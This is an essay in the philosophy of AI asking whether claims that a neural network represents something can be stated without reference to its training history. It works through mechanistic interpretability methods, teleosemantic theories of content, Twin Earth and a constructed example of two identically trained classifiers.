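# Whether claims about what a neural network represents can be stated without reference to its training history

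## What does it mean to say that a network represents something?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers until the program does well on a collection of examples. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to work out how the numbers inside a network produce its outputs. Many findings in this field are claims that some part of a network represents something, such as a landmark or the position of the pieces in a board game.

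Researchers usually base claims about what a network represents on the finished network alone. Several influential theories in the philosophy of mind, however, hold that what a state represents depends partly on how it came about, which for a network means its training. If such a theory is true of networks, then a claim about what a network represents is partly a claim about its training, even if the researchers never examined that training. So it matters whether they can state the claim in full without mentioning training, perhaps by describing something inside the network instead.

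### Weights, activations and features

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers that the network computes for each input, layer by layer, from the input and the weights. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer works on a list of numbers for every piece of text, and each component adds its output to that list. The list is a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry. Researchers call this space the activation space.

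At each training step, the network processes some examples, a formula called the objective scores its outputs, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during training, and people usually use the last one.

Much early work looked for representations in single units, or neurons. But one unit often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and so do attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text). Many researchers therefore look for directions in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, if h(x) is the vector of activations that an input x produces and φ is the direction for a concept, then the projection φᵀh(x)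 measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h(x) pushes the network's behaviour towards that concept. In the best-known early example, the vector for "queen" lies close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female vector.

The linear representation hypothesis has exceptions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right on this evidence.

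Most of the evidence for particular directions comes from two tools. One is the probe, a small model that a researcher trains to read some property off the activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues applied linear probes to a network trained on records of Othello games. Lee and colleagues report that probes trained to tell black stones from white scored only 62 to 75 per cent, while probes trained to tell the mover's own stones from the opponent's reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. The network was the same in both cases, and only the researchers' hypothesis about what it represented had changed.

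A good probe score shows that the information is present in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers intervene by changing an activation and measuring the downstream effects. When a team at the AI company Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and amplified it, the model wrote more about the bridge.

Barez and colleagues define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence or expression of the concept and also causally affects it. One can check both conditions on a single checkpoint, given a set of inputs to run through it. Lee and colleagues are stricter, holding that a claim about linear representation is well defined only relative to a model, a location in that model, a definition of the feature and an evaluation dataset.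 They don't list training history, which fairly reflects how researchers in the field write their claims. But the omission doesn't show that claims can leave it out, because Lee and colleagues are concerned with making the hypothesis testable, not with what gives a direction its content.

In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host, Daniel Filan, asked Nanda how far the field is about the final network and how far it is about what training had incentivised. "To a first order, it's entirely about looking at the final network," Nanda answered. He described the core of the field as taking a single checkpoint and understanding it, even if that takes a lot of time and effort. He thought looking at training might still be necessary to explain "vestigial organs", parts that were useful early on and stayed in place after some later algorithm took over their function.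 He knew of no concrete case at the time, but said he would be very surprised if there were none.

The field has since widened, and the survey by Barez and colleagues has long chapters on how mechanisms form during training and on tracing behaviour back to training data. But its definition of mechanistic interpretability still mentions only a model's internal computations (its activations and the parameters that produce them) in relation to its behaviour.

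### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is ambiguous. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two founding papers of the field. In one, features are things inside the network that weights connect to each other, while in the other they are mostly things in the input that a neuron responds to, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. The standard philosophical terms for this distinction are "vehicle" and "content". The vehicle is the item inside the system that represents something, such as a unit, a direction or an attention head, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content.

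Researchers have not settled on one usage of "feature". In their 2026 surveys, Lee and colleagues use it for a concept or relation in the input, which is content, while Barez and colleagues use it for a structure in activation space, which is a vehicle. This difference causes few problems when everyone agrees what the structure represents. When they disagree, it helps to know whether the vehicle or the content is in dispute, because a researcher can locate a vehicle exactly and still be wrong about its content.

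*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists the relations that might give a vehicle in an AI model its content: its relation to inputs, to outputs, to training examples, or to other vehicles. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sorts much of the older philosophical literature into principles that base a state's content on what causes the state and principles that base it on how the system uses the state. Probes follow the first kind of principle, and interventions follow the second.

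The least demanding answer is that a network's internal state represents whatever it correlates with upstream, and this is often enough for machine learning. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a minimal sense in which any internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so that a person's heart rate represents their excitement. They point out two problems. First, correlation does not determine which of several things a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex may correlate at once with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture. Second, correlation does not account for mistakes. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for a cup on the right. We would like to say that their visual system misrepresents the cup's location, but its state carries exactly as much information about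 the scene as it would without the glasses.

In the philosophical sense, a state with content has a standard of correctness. If a state represents a circle, it is in error when no circle is there. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that engineers can do without this richer notion for most purposes, and that they need to explain what determines content only when they make stronger claims, such as that large models are converging on a picture of reality. This is reasonable, but a claim that a state inside a network is in error already goes beyond the engineering sense. One family of theories, teleosemantics, bases the standard of correctness on what a state was selected to do, and Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat training as the required kind of selection.

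### Broad and narrow content

The classic argument that content depends on things outside the system is a thought experiment from Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, abbreviated XYZ, which looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, Oscar₁ lives on Earth and his exact duplicate, Oscar₂, lives on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and interior monologue. Both say "water", but Oscar₁'s word is true of H₂O and Oscar₂'s is true of XYZ. Nothing inside the two men differs, so what is inside them cannot by itself determine what their words refer to. The human body is mostly water, so the two men are not quite exact duplicates, but Putnam has another version, with aluminium and molybdenum pans, that avoids this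 problem. Other philosophers soon extended the argument from words to thoughts.

Content of this sort is broad, meaning that it depends partly on facts outside the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines narrow content as content that the individual's intrinsic properties completely determine, so that any exact duplicate must share it. Philosophers disagree about whether narrow content exists, and those who believe in it disagree about what it is. Not everyone accepts Putnam's verdict, either. Some hold that the Oscars share all their contents, and others that each has both a broad content and a narrow one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* reports that people's intuitions differed when experimental philosophers asked them about such cases. Twin Earth is best taken as a clear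 illustration of what broad content would be, and as strong but contested evidence that ordinary content is broad.

Two systems are internal duplicates if they have the same architecture, weights and activations. Unlike a person, a network can easily be duplicated exactly by copying its file. However, the copy has the same training history as the original, so copying alone does not produce duplicates with different histories.

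A claim about a network's representations is narrow if it holds of every internal duplicate of the network, and ahistorical if it makes no reference to the past. Whether such a claim can be narrow is a separate question from whether it can be ahistorical. The table sorts the facts that a claim might depend on.

| | Present | Past |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal** | The current weights and activations, and what happens when someone intervenes on them | Earlier checkpoints and the updates between them |
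| **External** | The inputs that now reach the network, and what people or machines do with its outputs | The training data and labels, and what they were about |

A narrow claim may use only present facts about the network itself, while an ahistorical claim may also use present facts about its surroundings. Every narrow claim is therefore ahistorical, but many ahistorical claims are not narrow. An example is the claim that a unit's firing makes a sorting arm pick the red parts off the belt in front of it. This claim is ahistorical because it doesn't mention the past, but it isn't narrow, because it mentions a belt and parts and so might not be true of a duplicate of the network in another factory. Showing that content is broad, meaning that it depends on facts outside the network, is therefore not enough to show that interpretability needs training history.

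Putnam's Twin Earth case does not show whether content depends on present surroundings or on the past, because Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ differ both in what surrounds them now and in what they and their communities have dealt with before. Later cases separate the two. If Oscar₁ were moved to Twin Earth overnight without noticing, the liquid around him would be XYZ, but all his past dealings would have been with H₂O. Tyler Burge, one of the main defenders of broad content, accepts that a person's contents would not typically change at once after such a switch, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If he is right, present surroundings are not enough to fix content, and content also depends on the past. He also holds that contents shift gradually as the person settles in, so the influence of the earlier environment need not be permanent.

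### How a claim can depend on training

A researcher who constantly cites training may not be making claims about it. Training can relate to a claim in at least three ways, and only one of them makes the claim historical.

Training may be part of what makes a claim about a network's representations true. Similarly, a banknote is genuine only if the right authority issued it, so a physically identical copy made by anyone else is a forgery. Philosophers call this constitutive dependence, and it is the relation that matters for theories of historical content. If what a unit represents depends constitutively on its training, then two internally identical units with different training histories may represent different things.

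Training may instead be evidence for the claim. Anyone who knows that a network was trained only on Othello games has a good reason to probe it for the state of the board. In a subtler case, cited by Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues searched the language models GPT-J and OLMo for directions that stand for relations between words. They found directions for relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. Counting how often terms occur together in the training text can therefore help a researcher guess which relations have directions. But the claim that GPT-J has a country-to-capital direction is about GPT-J as it stands, and someone who has never seen the training text can test it.

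Training may instead explain why the claim is true. The same word counts may explain why the model has the direction, since many countries appeared beside their capitals in the training text. The history then explains a present fact but isn't part of it, so the fact can be described without the history, just as a surveyor can map a valley without knowing that a river carved it.

Training history can explain why a claim about a network is true, or it can be part of the claim itself. Nanda's example of vestigial parts shows how easy it is to confuse the two. "This attention head makes no difference to the output" is a claim about the finished network, though training may explain why such a useless head exists. "This attention head is vestigial" sounds like the same finding, but it is true only if the head once had a function. For any statement of the form "this direction represents X", the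 open question is whether "represents" describes only the finished network, as "makes no difference" does, or also its past, as "vestigial" does.

### A unit for circles, or for red

An example makes the question sharper. It is a constructed one and reports no experiment. A network sorts pictures of coloured shapes, and its earlier layers reduce each picture to two numbers. The number s is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The number c is +1 for red and −1 for green. A single unit then computes

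z = 0.3s + 0.7c

and fires if z > 0. Every circle in the training pictures was red and every square was green. The label was 1 for each red circle and 0 for each green square.

Two teams each trained such a network. They used the same picture files, the same column of 0/1 labels and the same random seed (the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples), so their finished weights are identical. But one team was labelling shape and used 1 to mean "circle", while the other was labelling colour and used 1 to mean "red".

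This makes no difference for the training pictures, but it does for a green circle. For that picture, z = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 in both networks, so neither unit fires. If we take a silent unit to represent that the property is absent, the results for the four possible pictures are as follows.

| Picture | z | Fires? | If the unit represents "circle" | If the unit represents "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
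| Red circle | +1.0 | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| Green square | −1.0 | No | Correct | Correct |
| Green circle | −0.4 | No | Error | Correct |
| Red square | +0.4 | Yes | Error | Correct |

A natural view is that the unit represents red in both networks because it responds to colour, and that the shape team got a colour detector by accident. This view is defensible, and it does not refer to training history. It implies that the shape team's unit makes no mistake when it does not respond to a green circle. At most, the network does not do what its makers wanted. Someone who thinks that content depends on history can say instead that the shape team's unit represents "circle" and is in error, while its duplicate represents "red" and is correct.

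The colour team cannot claim that training favoured colour, either. In the training pictures s and c are always equal, so each step of plain gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, changes the two weights by the same amount. Training therefore set the sum of the weights, but the gap of 0.4 between them must have come from the random starting values that the seed produced.

In terms of the earlier table, the two networks have the same internal present and the same internal past, since each went through the same checkpoints in the same order. Suppose that both teams have also disbanded and the two files sit unused on one server, so that their present surroundings match too. The networks then differ only in their external past, and only in a small part of it, because the pictures and labels were also identical, bit for bit. "Training history" therefore has to include what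 the data and labels were about, as well as the data, the objective and the sequence of updates. An auditor with every file, log and checkpoint from both projects would still have to ask someone from each team what a 1 had meant.

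## Why might training history fix what a state represents?

The shape team and the colour team have identical files, so anyone who thinks their units represent different things needs a reason to consider training history. Philosophers have offered one since the 1980s. It starts from the difficulty of explaining error if a state represents whatever it responds to.

### The disjunction problem

If a state represented whatever caused it, it could never misrepresent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an example. Out of the corner of your eye, you see crumpled paper blowing along the street and take it for a cat. You would naturally say that your state represents a cat and is wrong this time. But paper caused the state, so on this causal theory the state represents "cat or crumpled paper", which is correct because crumpled paper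 was there. Every other apparent error adds another item to the list in the same way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or", a name that goes back to Jerry Fodor.

Measuring what a unit's firing correlates with, instead of what causes it, doesn't show which firings are errors. Suppose that 97 per cent of the pictures that make a unit in an image classifier fire show a cat, and the other 3 per cent show a fox in snow. "Cat" fits 97 per cent of the firings, but "cat or fox in snow" fits all of them. If the unit represents whatever fits best, the disjunctive description will always win and the unit can never be wrong. A researcher who labels it "cat detector, some false positives" has used something other than the record of firings to decide that the foxes are errors.

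One solution is to let only certain occasions settle the content, so that whatever sets the state off at other times can count as an error. These could be the past occasions on which the state acquired its function. That history also provides a standard that present behaviour can fall short of. A diseased pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, even though it is not now disposed to do so. On the usual account, it has this function because natural selection preserved glands of this type for secreting melatonin. Teleosemantics is an attempt to explain misrepresentation as a malfunction of this sort.

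### Dretske: what learning recruited the state for

Fred Dretske's theory starts from a relation he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if P(C | R) = 1, given suitable background conditions. The relation doesn't have to follow from a law of nature. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. If squirrels start ringing them too, a ringing doorbell no longer indicates this.

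Indication leaves no room for error, because if R indicates C and R occurs, then C is there. Dretske used learning to get from indication to representation:

1. An animal has an internal state R that happens to indicate C.
2. Some movement M pays off when C is present.
3. Learning connects R to M, and does so because R indicates C.
4. R now has the function of indicating C, and therefore represents C.
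5. Later on, R sometimes occurs without C. It then fails in its function and misrepresents.

R may carry information about many things, but the "because" in step 3 means that it represents only the one that explains why learning put R in control of M. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, describes this as a distinction between two kinds of cause. The triggering cause of the movement is R occurring now. The structuring cause is the fact that R indicated C in the past, which explains why R triggers that movement rather than another.

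Dretske himself found a gap in the theory. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. The bacteria have made a mistake only if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment. If their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, the magnets worked correctly. The history of selection doesn't settle which function they have. The bacteria found the sediment by following the field, so selection for indicating one was also selection for indicating the other.

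In 1986 Dretske replied that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. If it can, there is no closed list of nearer signals for its state to represent instead. Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, which closes the list. Freezing a network's weights after training also closes the list, so Dretske's reply would not help much with most networks in use. Dretske later stopped treating this ability to learn as a requirement for having content at all.

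### Millikan: what the users of the state needed

Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use a state, which she calls its consumers. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the consumers are the other beavers, which dive for cover. When a frog's visual system reacts to something small, dark and moving, the consumer is the system that shoots out the tongue.

To find what the frog's state represents, we look at past occasions when tongue-shooting helped frogs survive and so helped preserve the tongue-shooting system. We then ask how the state had to match the world for that to happen. Frogs benefited only when there was food where they snapped, so the state represents food. A lead pellet of the right size would trigger the same state, but swallowing pellets never helped frogs survive, so in that case the state is in error.

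This theory allows R to have been unreliable, as long as it matched C often enough for its users to benefit, even if most of the frog's snaps missed. However, the theory has trouble keeping some other conditions for success out of the content. Millikan can exclude oxygen and gravity, which the frogs also needed, because they don't vary with the state. The absence of a hungry crow and the fly's freedom from infection are harder to exclude, and critics have complained that the theory makes the content absurdly specific.

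Pietroski raises a different objection with a story about creatures called the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. The mutants enjoy seeing red, so each morning they climb a hill to see something red. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutants survive and spread, though a modern kimu may never have met a snorf. On Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf, because that is what the ancestors' survival depended on. Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red. He notes that if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk up to it. Millikan accepts that B represents the absence of snorf, and replies that what a state represents can differ from what causes it.

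An interpretability researcher who tested B with a probe and a set of coloured cards would agree with Pietroski and report that it detects red. But the kimu's history doesn't settle the matter by itself, since on some other teleological theories the same history makes B represent red. So even if history fixes content, it remains open whether the relevant part is what the state responded to or what made responding worthwhile.

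### Training as selection

These theories can apply to selection processes other than biological evolution. Dretske's was conditioning within an animal's lifetime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garson proposes that it is enough for some items to persist at the expense of others, even if nothing copies itself.

Goldstein and Levinstein extend the idea to neural networks in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Configurations of weights that reduce the loss (the objective's measure of error) tend to stay, much as traits that raise fitness tend to spread, so they propose that a configuration's function depends on its role in reducing the loss. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random while training moves each weight in the direction of lower loss, because either process gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Their reasoning seems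 right on this point, and nothing in Dretske's five steps requires random variation.

It is harder to say which parts of a network training selected, and for what. Hearts thump, but natural selection preserved them because they pump blood. Networks also have by-products, as well as leftovers from their random starting weights, such as the 0.4 gap between the shape and colour weights in the two teams' unit. So a teleosemanticist can't conclude that a direction in a trained network has the function of carrying information about X just because it carries that information. She also needs evidence that the network has the direction because carrying that information lowered the loss. Neither a probe nor an intervention on the finished network provides this evidence.

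Most teleosemanticists accept that people or animals that are internal duplicates can differ in what they represent. They accept this even for Swampman, who is an accidental duplicate of a person and has no history of his own.

### Can training on text give a state content about the world?

A language model receives only text, and pre-training, the usual first stage of its training, rewards it only for predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). So even someone who accepts that training is selection may doubt that it selects for anything outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a model's vectors could be about uranium or rainstorms, and not just about other vectors. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and argue that only referential grounding, the link between a representation and what it is about, bears on this problem.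 Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees on that point but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They add the second condition because information alone doesn't allow for truth and falsehood. They also argue that shared structure isn't enough for representation. The vectors for colour words, for instance, stand in roughly the same relations to each other as the colours do, but almost any set of items maps onto many others.

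They think language models meet the first condition indirectly, because the world shapes what people write, and what people write shapes the model. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can still think about it because they have heard or read about it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a model trained only to predict text succeeds whenever it predicts the right token. If a million web pages repeat a myth, the model succeeds by repeating it too. Coelho Mollo and Millière need a kind of training in which success depends on facts about the world, and they suggest two.

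The more straightforward one is fine-tuning on human preferences. The model answers each question several times, and people rank the answers by norms such as truthfulness and harmlessness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. States that help to produce true answers survive training because they carry information about the facts. If the finished model gives a false answer, it misrepresents the facts because it has failed at a function that training gave it.

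They are more tentative about the other route, text prediction alone. In their blog post about the published paper, they argue that it may be enough in tightly constrained domains such as board games. A model predicts legal moves better if it keeps track of the board, so training may select for states that track it. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar but broader argument: some grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook, so training on prediction can also favor states that track the world. The 2023 version of the grounding paper had also appealed to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. This changes no weights, so any function that came from it would depend on the prompt as well as on training.

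The fine-tuning argument faces the same problem as the bacteria example. Raters reward answers they believe to be true, so when they share a misconception, training rewards it. "What a rater would approve of" therefore accounts for every reward, whereas "true" accounts for only most of them, just as "cat or fox in snow" fitted every firing of the unit. A follower of Millikan can reply that the description that best fits the rewards need not be what the state represents. Raters approve of accurate answers largely because they know some facts, and those facts belong in any full explanation of why the state survived. This reply is reasonable, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of historical theory.

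Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude from their two conditions that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a model that learns from millions of such recordings to predict the next few seconds. The model would have far more information about the structure of the world than a text model does. But it would still be predicting recordings, and for grounding, its training would still have to give it a function that concerned the world. They also allow that training may have selected a state for tracking something useful that no human concept matches, in which case any label a researcher gives the state will be somewhat wrong.

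### Word embeddings

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* reaches a more modest conclusion about a simpler system. An embedding is the vector that a network assigns to a word. According to the abstract for an earlier Umeå University talk of the same title, he begins with Word2Vec, a 2013 algorithm, because it is relatively straightforward, with no attention heads or fine-tuning.

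In one common version of Word2Vec, each word w has a vector v(w), each possible neighbour c has a vector u(c), and the model treats c as a likely neighbour of w when the product u(c)·v(w) is large. Training adjusts the vectors until these predictions match the text. In Millikan's terms, the consumer is the part of the model that predicts neighbours, and it succeeded during training when the vector for "cat" matched the words that appear near "cat". Whether cats have whiskers mattered to that success only insofar as people write "whiskers" near "cat". Mallory therefore concludes that the descriptive contents of embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. He classes embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's term for signals that both describe and direct, like the beaver's splash, which means both that there is danger and that it is time to dive.

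On Mallory's analysis, the fixed vector that leads from "king" to "queen" in Word2Vec would represent a difference between the contexts of two groups of words, rather than the difference between male and female that it appears to represent. Probes and vector arithmetic would give the same results on either reading. Anyone who prefers the reading about male and female has to argue, as Goldstein and Levinstein do for larger models, that tracking the world was a means to predicting the text and that the function includes tracking the world. This is hard to argue for Word2Vec, because its training objective directly concerns which words occur near each other. It is easier for a model that tracks an Othello board, since the position on the board explains the pattern of legal moves far more simply than any list of move sequences could.

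### Meaning that comes from other people

A second argument for looking outside the system does not rely on selection. In *Individualism and the Mental*, Tyler Burge (1979) imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. One day he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge then keeps the man exactly as he is, with the same bodily history and sensations, but changes the language around him. In this second community, people also apply the word "arthritis" to ailments like the one in his thigh, so the man's sentence is true there. Burge concludes that in the second community the man has no thoughts about arthritis, because neither he nor anyone who taught him the word has ever used it for that disease.

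The same inner state is thus mistaken in one community and correct in the other, and the shape team would say the same about the two networks. But like Twin Earth, the case doesn't separate the role of the past from that of the present, because Burge changes the community's past and present practice together. A person belongs to a linguistic community partly because he learned his words there and partly because he now accepts correction from its members.

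A language model's connection to a community of speakers comes, at least initially, from its training text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this connection may be enough for the model's words to refer. People produced the training text using words that already referred to things. Someone who has only read the name "Aristotle" can refer to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. If wind and rain had scratched the same letters into a rock, there would be no such chain. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to AI more broadly and discuss SmartCredit, an imaginary system that rates loan applicants. They suggest that its output may mean "high risk" because its causal history connects it to that property, whatever goes on inside the system. They also warn that existing theories are fitted too closely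 to human speakers and need to be made somewhat more abstract before they apply to machines.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces a chain from people's dealings with the world to their language, then to the training data, and then through optimisation to a model's parameters and internal states. Human practice remains the source of the grounding, but the model inherits a stable numerical structure that plays a causal role.

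This route requires less of training than teleosemantics does, since training need only connect the model to speakers, not give its states a function. It is also less useful to interpretability researchers. Burge, Mandelkern and Linzen are concerned with what people think and what words refer to, while interpretability researchers make claims about things like a direction in the eleventh layer, which isn't a word in anyone's language. Goldstein and Levinstein separate the question of whether a model's outputs have meaning from the question of what its internal states represent. Even if the word "arthritis" in a model's output refers to arthritis, a direction inside the model may not. The connection to speakers also might not depend on training, since a model that English speakers use and correct every day has ties to English now, whatever text it learned from.

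### Buckner's dilemma

Buckner argues that theories which base content on past learning can't easily account for both determinate content and the possibility of error. He mainly criticizes Dretske, and his argument depends on how strict indication has to be during learning.

Suppose a neural state N represents whatever feature F it correlated with perfectly during learning, so that P(F | N) = 1 throughout. N can then be wrong only later, in some other environment. Buckner objects that no real learner is like this. Animals make mistakes while they are learning, their environments are noisy and sometimes deceptive, and experts keep improving for decades, so learning often has no end point after which errors could begin. Neural networks don't fit this account either, because their units misfire during training as well as after it, and developers often keep training a model that is already in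 use.

If a looser correlation is enough, errors during learning are possible, but N will correlate loosely with many things at once. Buckner's example is a state that makes a bird peck. While the bird was learning, the state indicated, to various degrees, a housefly, a fly, prey, and a small dark moving speck. Reinforcement is sensitive only to how well each of these correlates with reward, and they all do to some extent. The disjunction problem therefore recurs within the learning period, which was meant to solve it.

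Millikan has the best reply. Her account doesn't depend on how strong the correlation was, so it allows any number of errors during learning. It still excludes the speck, because specks as such don't feed birds. This avoids the first half of the dilemma and weakens the second, but it doesn't determine whether the content is "fly" or "prey", or whether it includes the absence of crows.

A defender of historical content might add that the view is more plausible for networks than for the bird, because a network's objective is an explicit formula and its training data are recorded, whereas nobody wrote down what counted as success for the bird's ancestors. These records do rule out many candidate contents. However, a classifier's formula compares an output with a label, so it defines agreement with the label exactly but doesn't settle what the label is about. Buckner abandons the appeal to the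 past and looks instead at how a system goes on to correct its own errors.

### Which stage of training counts?

Biologists face a version of this problem. Penguins' ancestors evolved forelimbs for flight, but a penguin's flippers no longer have that function. Some philosophers conclude that only recent selection fixes a trait's function. Neander and Rosenberg propose to divide a lineage at the points where selection for some effect starts and stops, and to determine the trait's function from the segment it is now in.

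A modern language model is trained in stages, and what a direction in it represents may depend on which stages count. Imagine that pre-training produces a direction that is active for statements people commonly make, because this helped to predict text. Fine-tuning then rewards true answers, and the model uses the same direction, unchanged, to produce them. The direction represents "people say this" if the first stage counts, and "this is true" if the most recent stage counts. Suppose a second company fine-tunes the same pre-trained model to write convincing dialogue for fictional characters, again without changing the direction. A rule that counts only recent selection implies that the direction represents truth in one company's model and something like plausibility in the other's, even though the direction and its activations are the same in both.

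Fine-tuning can arguably give a function to a direction it left unchanged, because selection in biology can maintain a trait without changing it, by removing harmful mutations. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on something similar when they describe states that persist through fine-tuning because they help with true answers. Gradient descent doesn't select among variants, but its updates are noisy, and when one batch of examples pushes a useful weight off course, later batches tend to push it back. If that happened, fine-tuning maintained the direction. If the direction never moved, we can make only the counterfactual claim that training would have restored it.

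Another option is to let different stages of training, or different components, have their own contents. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest something like this for systems built from several parts with different histories. This is a sensible way to avoid an arbitrary choice, but it makes the claim "this direction represents truth" incomplete unless someone specifies the stage of training.

### Back to circles and red

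The two teams' networks are a severe test because selection went exactly the same way in both. Every update also changed the shape weight and the colour weight equally, so no training step kept the unit for its response to one feature rather than the other.

Dretske's theory can't determine whether the unit represents circles, red things or red circles. During training, its firing came to indicate all three with probability 1, so even the strict notion of indication, which was supposed to make content determinate, rules none of them out. Millikan's question doesn't settle the matter either. The unit's output was successful when it matched the label, and whenever it did, the picture's colour and shape both fitted the label.

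Only the labellers' practice differs. The shape team would have labelled a green circle 1, and the colour team would have labelled it 0. Their practice can determine what the unit represents, but selection then plays no part, and relying on the practice creates a problem for teleosemantics. The theory is meant to explain how meaning arises from things that have none, so the functions it starts from can't depend on what anybody meant. If the unit represents "circle" because the shape team meant "circle" by 1, its content derives from what they meant, as the meaning of a fuel gauge derives from its makers. Burge's argument fits the case better, since the two teams are like two communities that use one word differently.

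A teleosemanticist could reply by accepting that selection fixes the same content in both networks, perhaps "red circle", the most specific condition that held whenever the unit succeeded. Firing for a red square would then be an error, and not firing for a green circle would be correct, whichever team had trained the unit. Content would still depend on training history, because it depends on which pictures were in the training set, but the teleosemanticist would have to give up the claim that the two teams' units represent different things.

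She can also point out that the example is unusually tidy. If the training pictures had included a single green circle, the teams would have labelled it differently and their networks would have ended up with different weights. A large and varied dataset resolves most such ambiguities, so the labellers' intentions matter only for distinctions that the data never tested. That is true, but no finite set of pictures tests every distinction, and a network is most likely to go wrong on new inputs that depend on the untested ones.

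She can also count designers' choices as a kind of selection, which Coelho Mollo and Millière note they are for networks as for other artefacts. A careful team would have tested the shape network on a green circle, seen it fail and discarded it. But the team in the example never ran that test, so no such selection took place.

The opposite response is that the labellers' intentions show what the network was for, but have no bearing on what it represents. The intentions affected neither the training updates nor what either network does with any picture, so they can't help to explain its behaviour. This objection seems decisive for someone who wants to know how the unit works. It has less force for someone who wants to know whether the unit is working properly, because when neither unit activates for a green circle, the shape team has a fault to repair and the colour team does not.

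## Can content be defined from the inside of the network alone?

The two teams' units respond identically to every picture, but concluding from this that they represent the same thing would require narrow content, the kind that depends only on what is inside the network. With a workable definition of narrow content, researchers could use it in place of historical content. Philosophers have proposed several definitions since the 1980s, but most have trouble settling whether the unit is wrong about a green circle.

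### The causal argument

Jerry Fodor gave an influential argument in 1987 that narrow content must exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines it with three premises:

1. Mental states cause behaviour because of their content. You go to the tap because you want water and believe that the tap supplies it.
2. A thing's causal powers depend only on what it is like internally, so exact duplicates have the same causal powers.
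3. Broad content is not internal, so exact duplicates can differ in it.

If causal powers are internal and broad content isn't, then broad content can't enable a state to cause behaviour. But according to the opening premise, some content does, so mental states must also have narrow content that duplicates share.

Two arguments support the premise about causal powers. The first is that causation is local, meaning that surroundings can affect what someone does only by first changing something inside them. The second is that we compare powers in the same setting. An astronaut on the Moon may lift a weight that you can't lift on Earth, but that doesn't make the astronaut stronger. Similarly, one of Putnam's Oscars gets H₂O from his tap and the other gets XYZ, but both would get the same liquid from the same tap.

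Networks fit this premise very well, because what the labels meant can affect the unit now only through the weights, and the weights are the same in both networks. If someone swapped the two files, neither team could tell.

Burge accepts that causation is local but denies that we have to classify causes by their local features, because we usually identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. For example, we can reasonably classify a heart and a similar organ whose function is to pump waste as different kinds of organ, even if a surgeon could successfully swap them. He also argues that actual psychological theories, such as David Marr's theory of vision, aren't limited to properties that physical duplicates share, though Gabriel Segal and Frances Egan dispute his reading of Marr.

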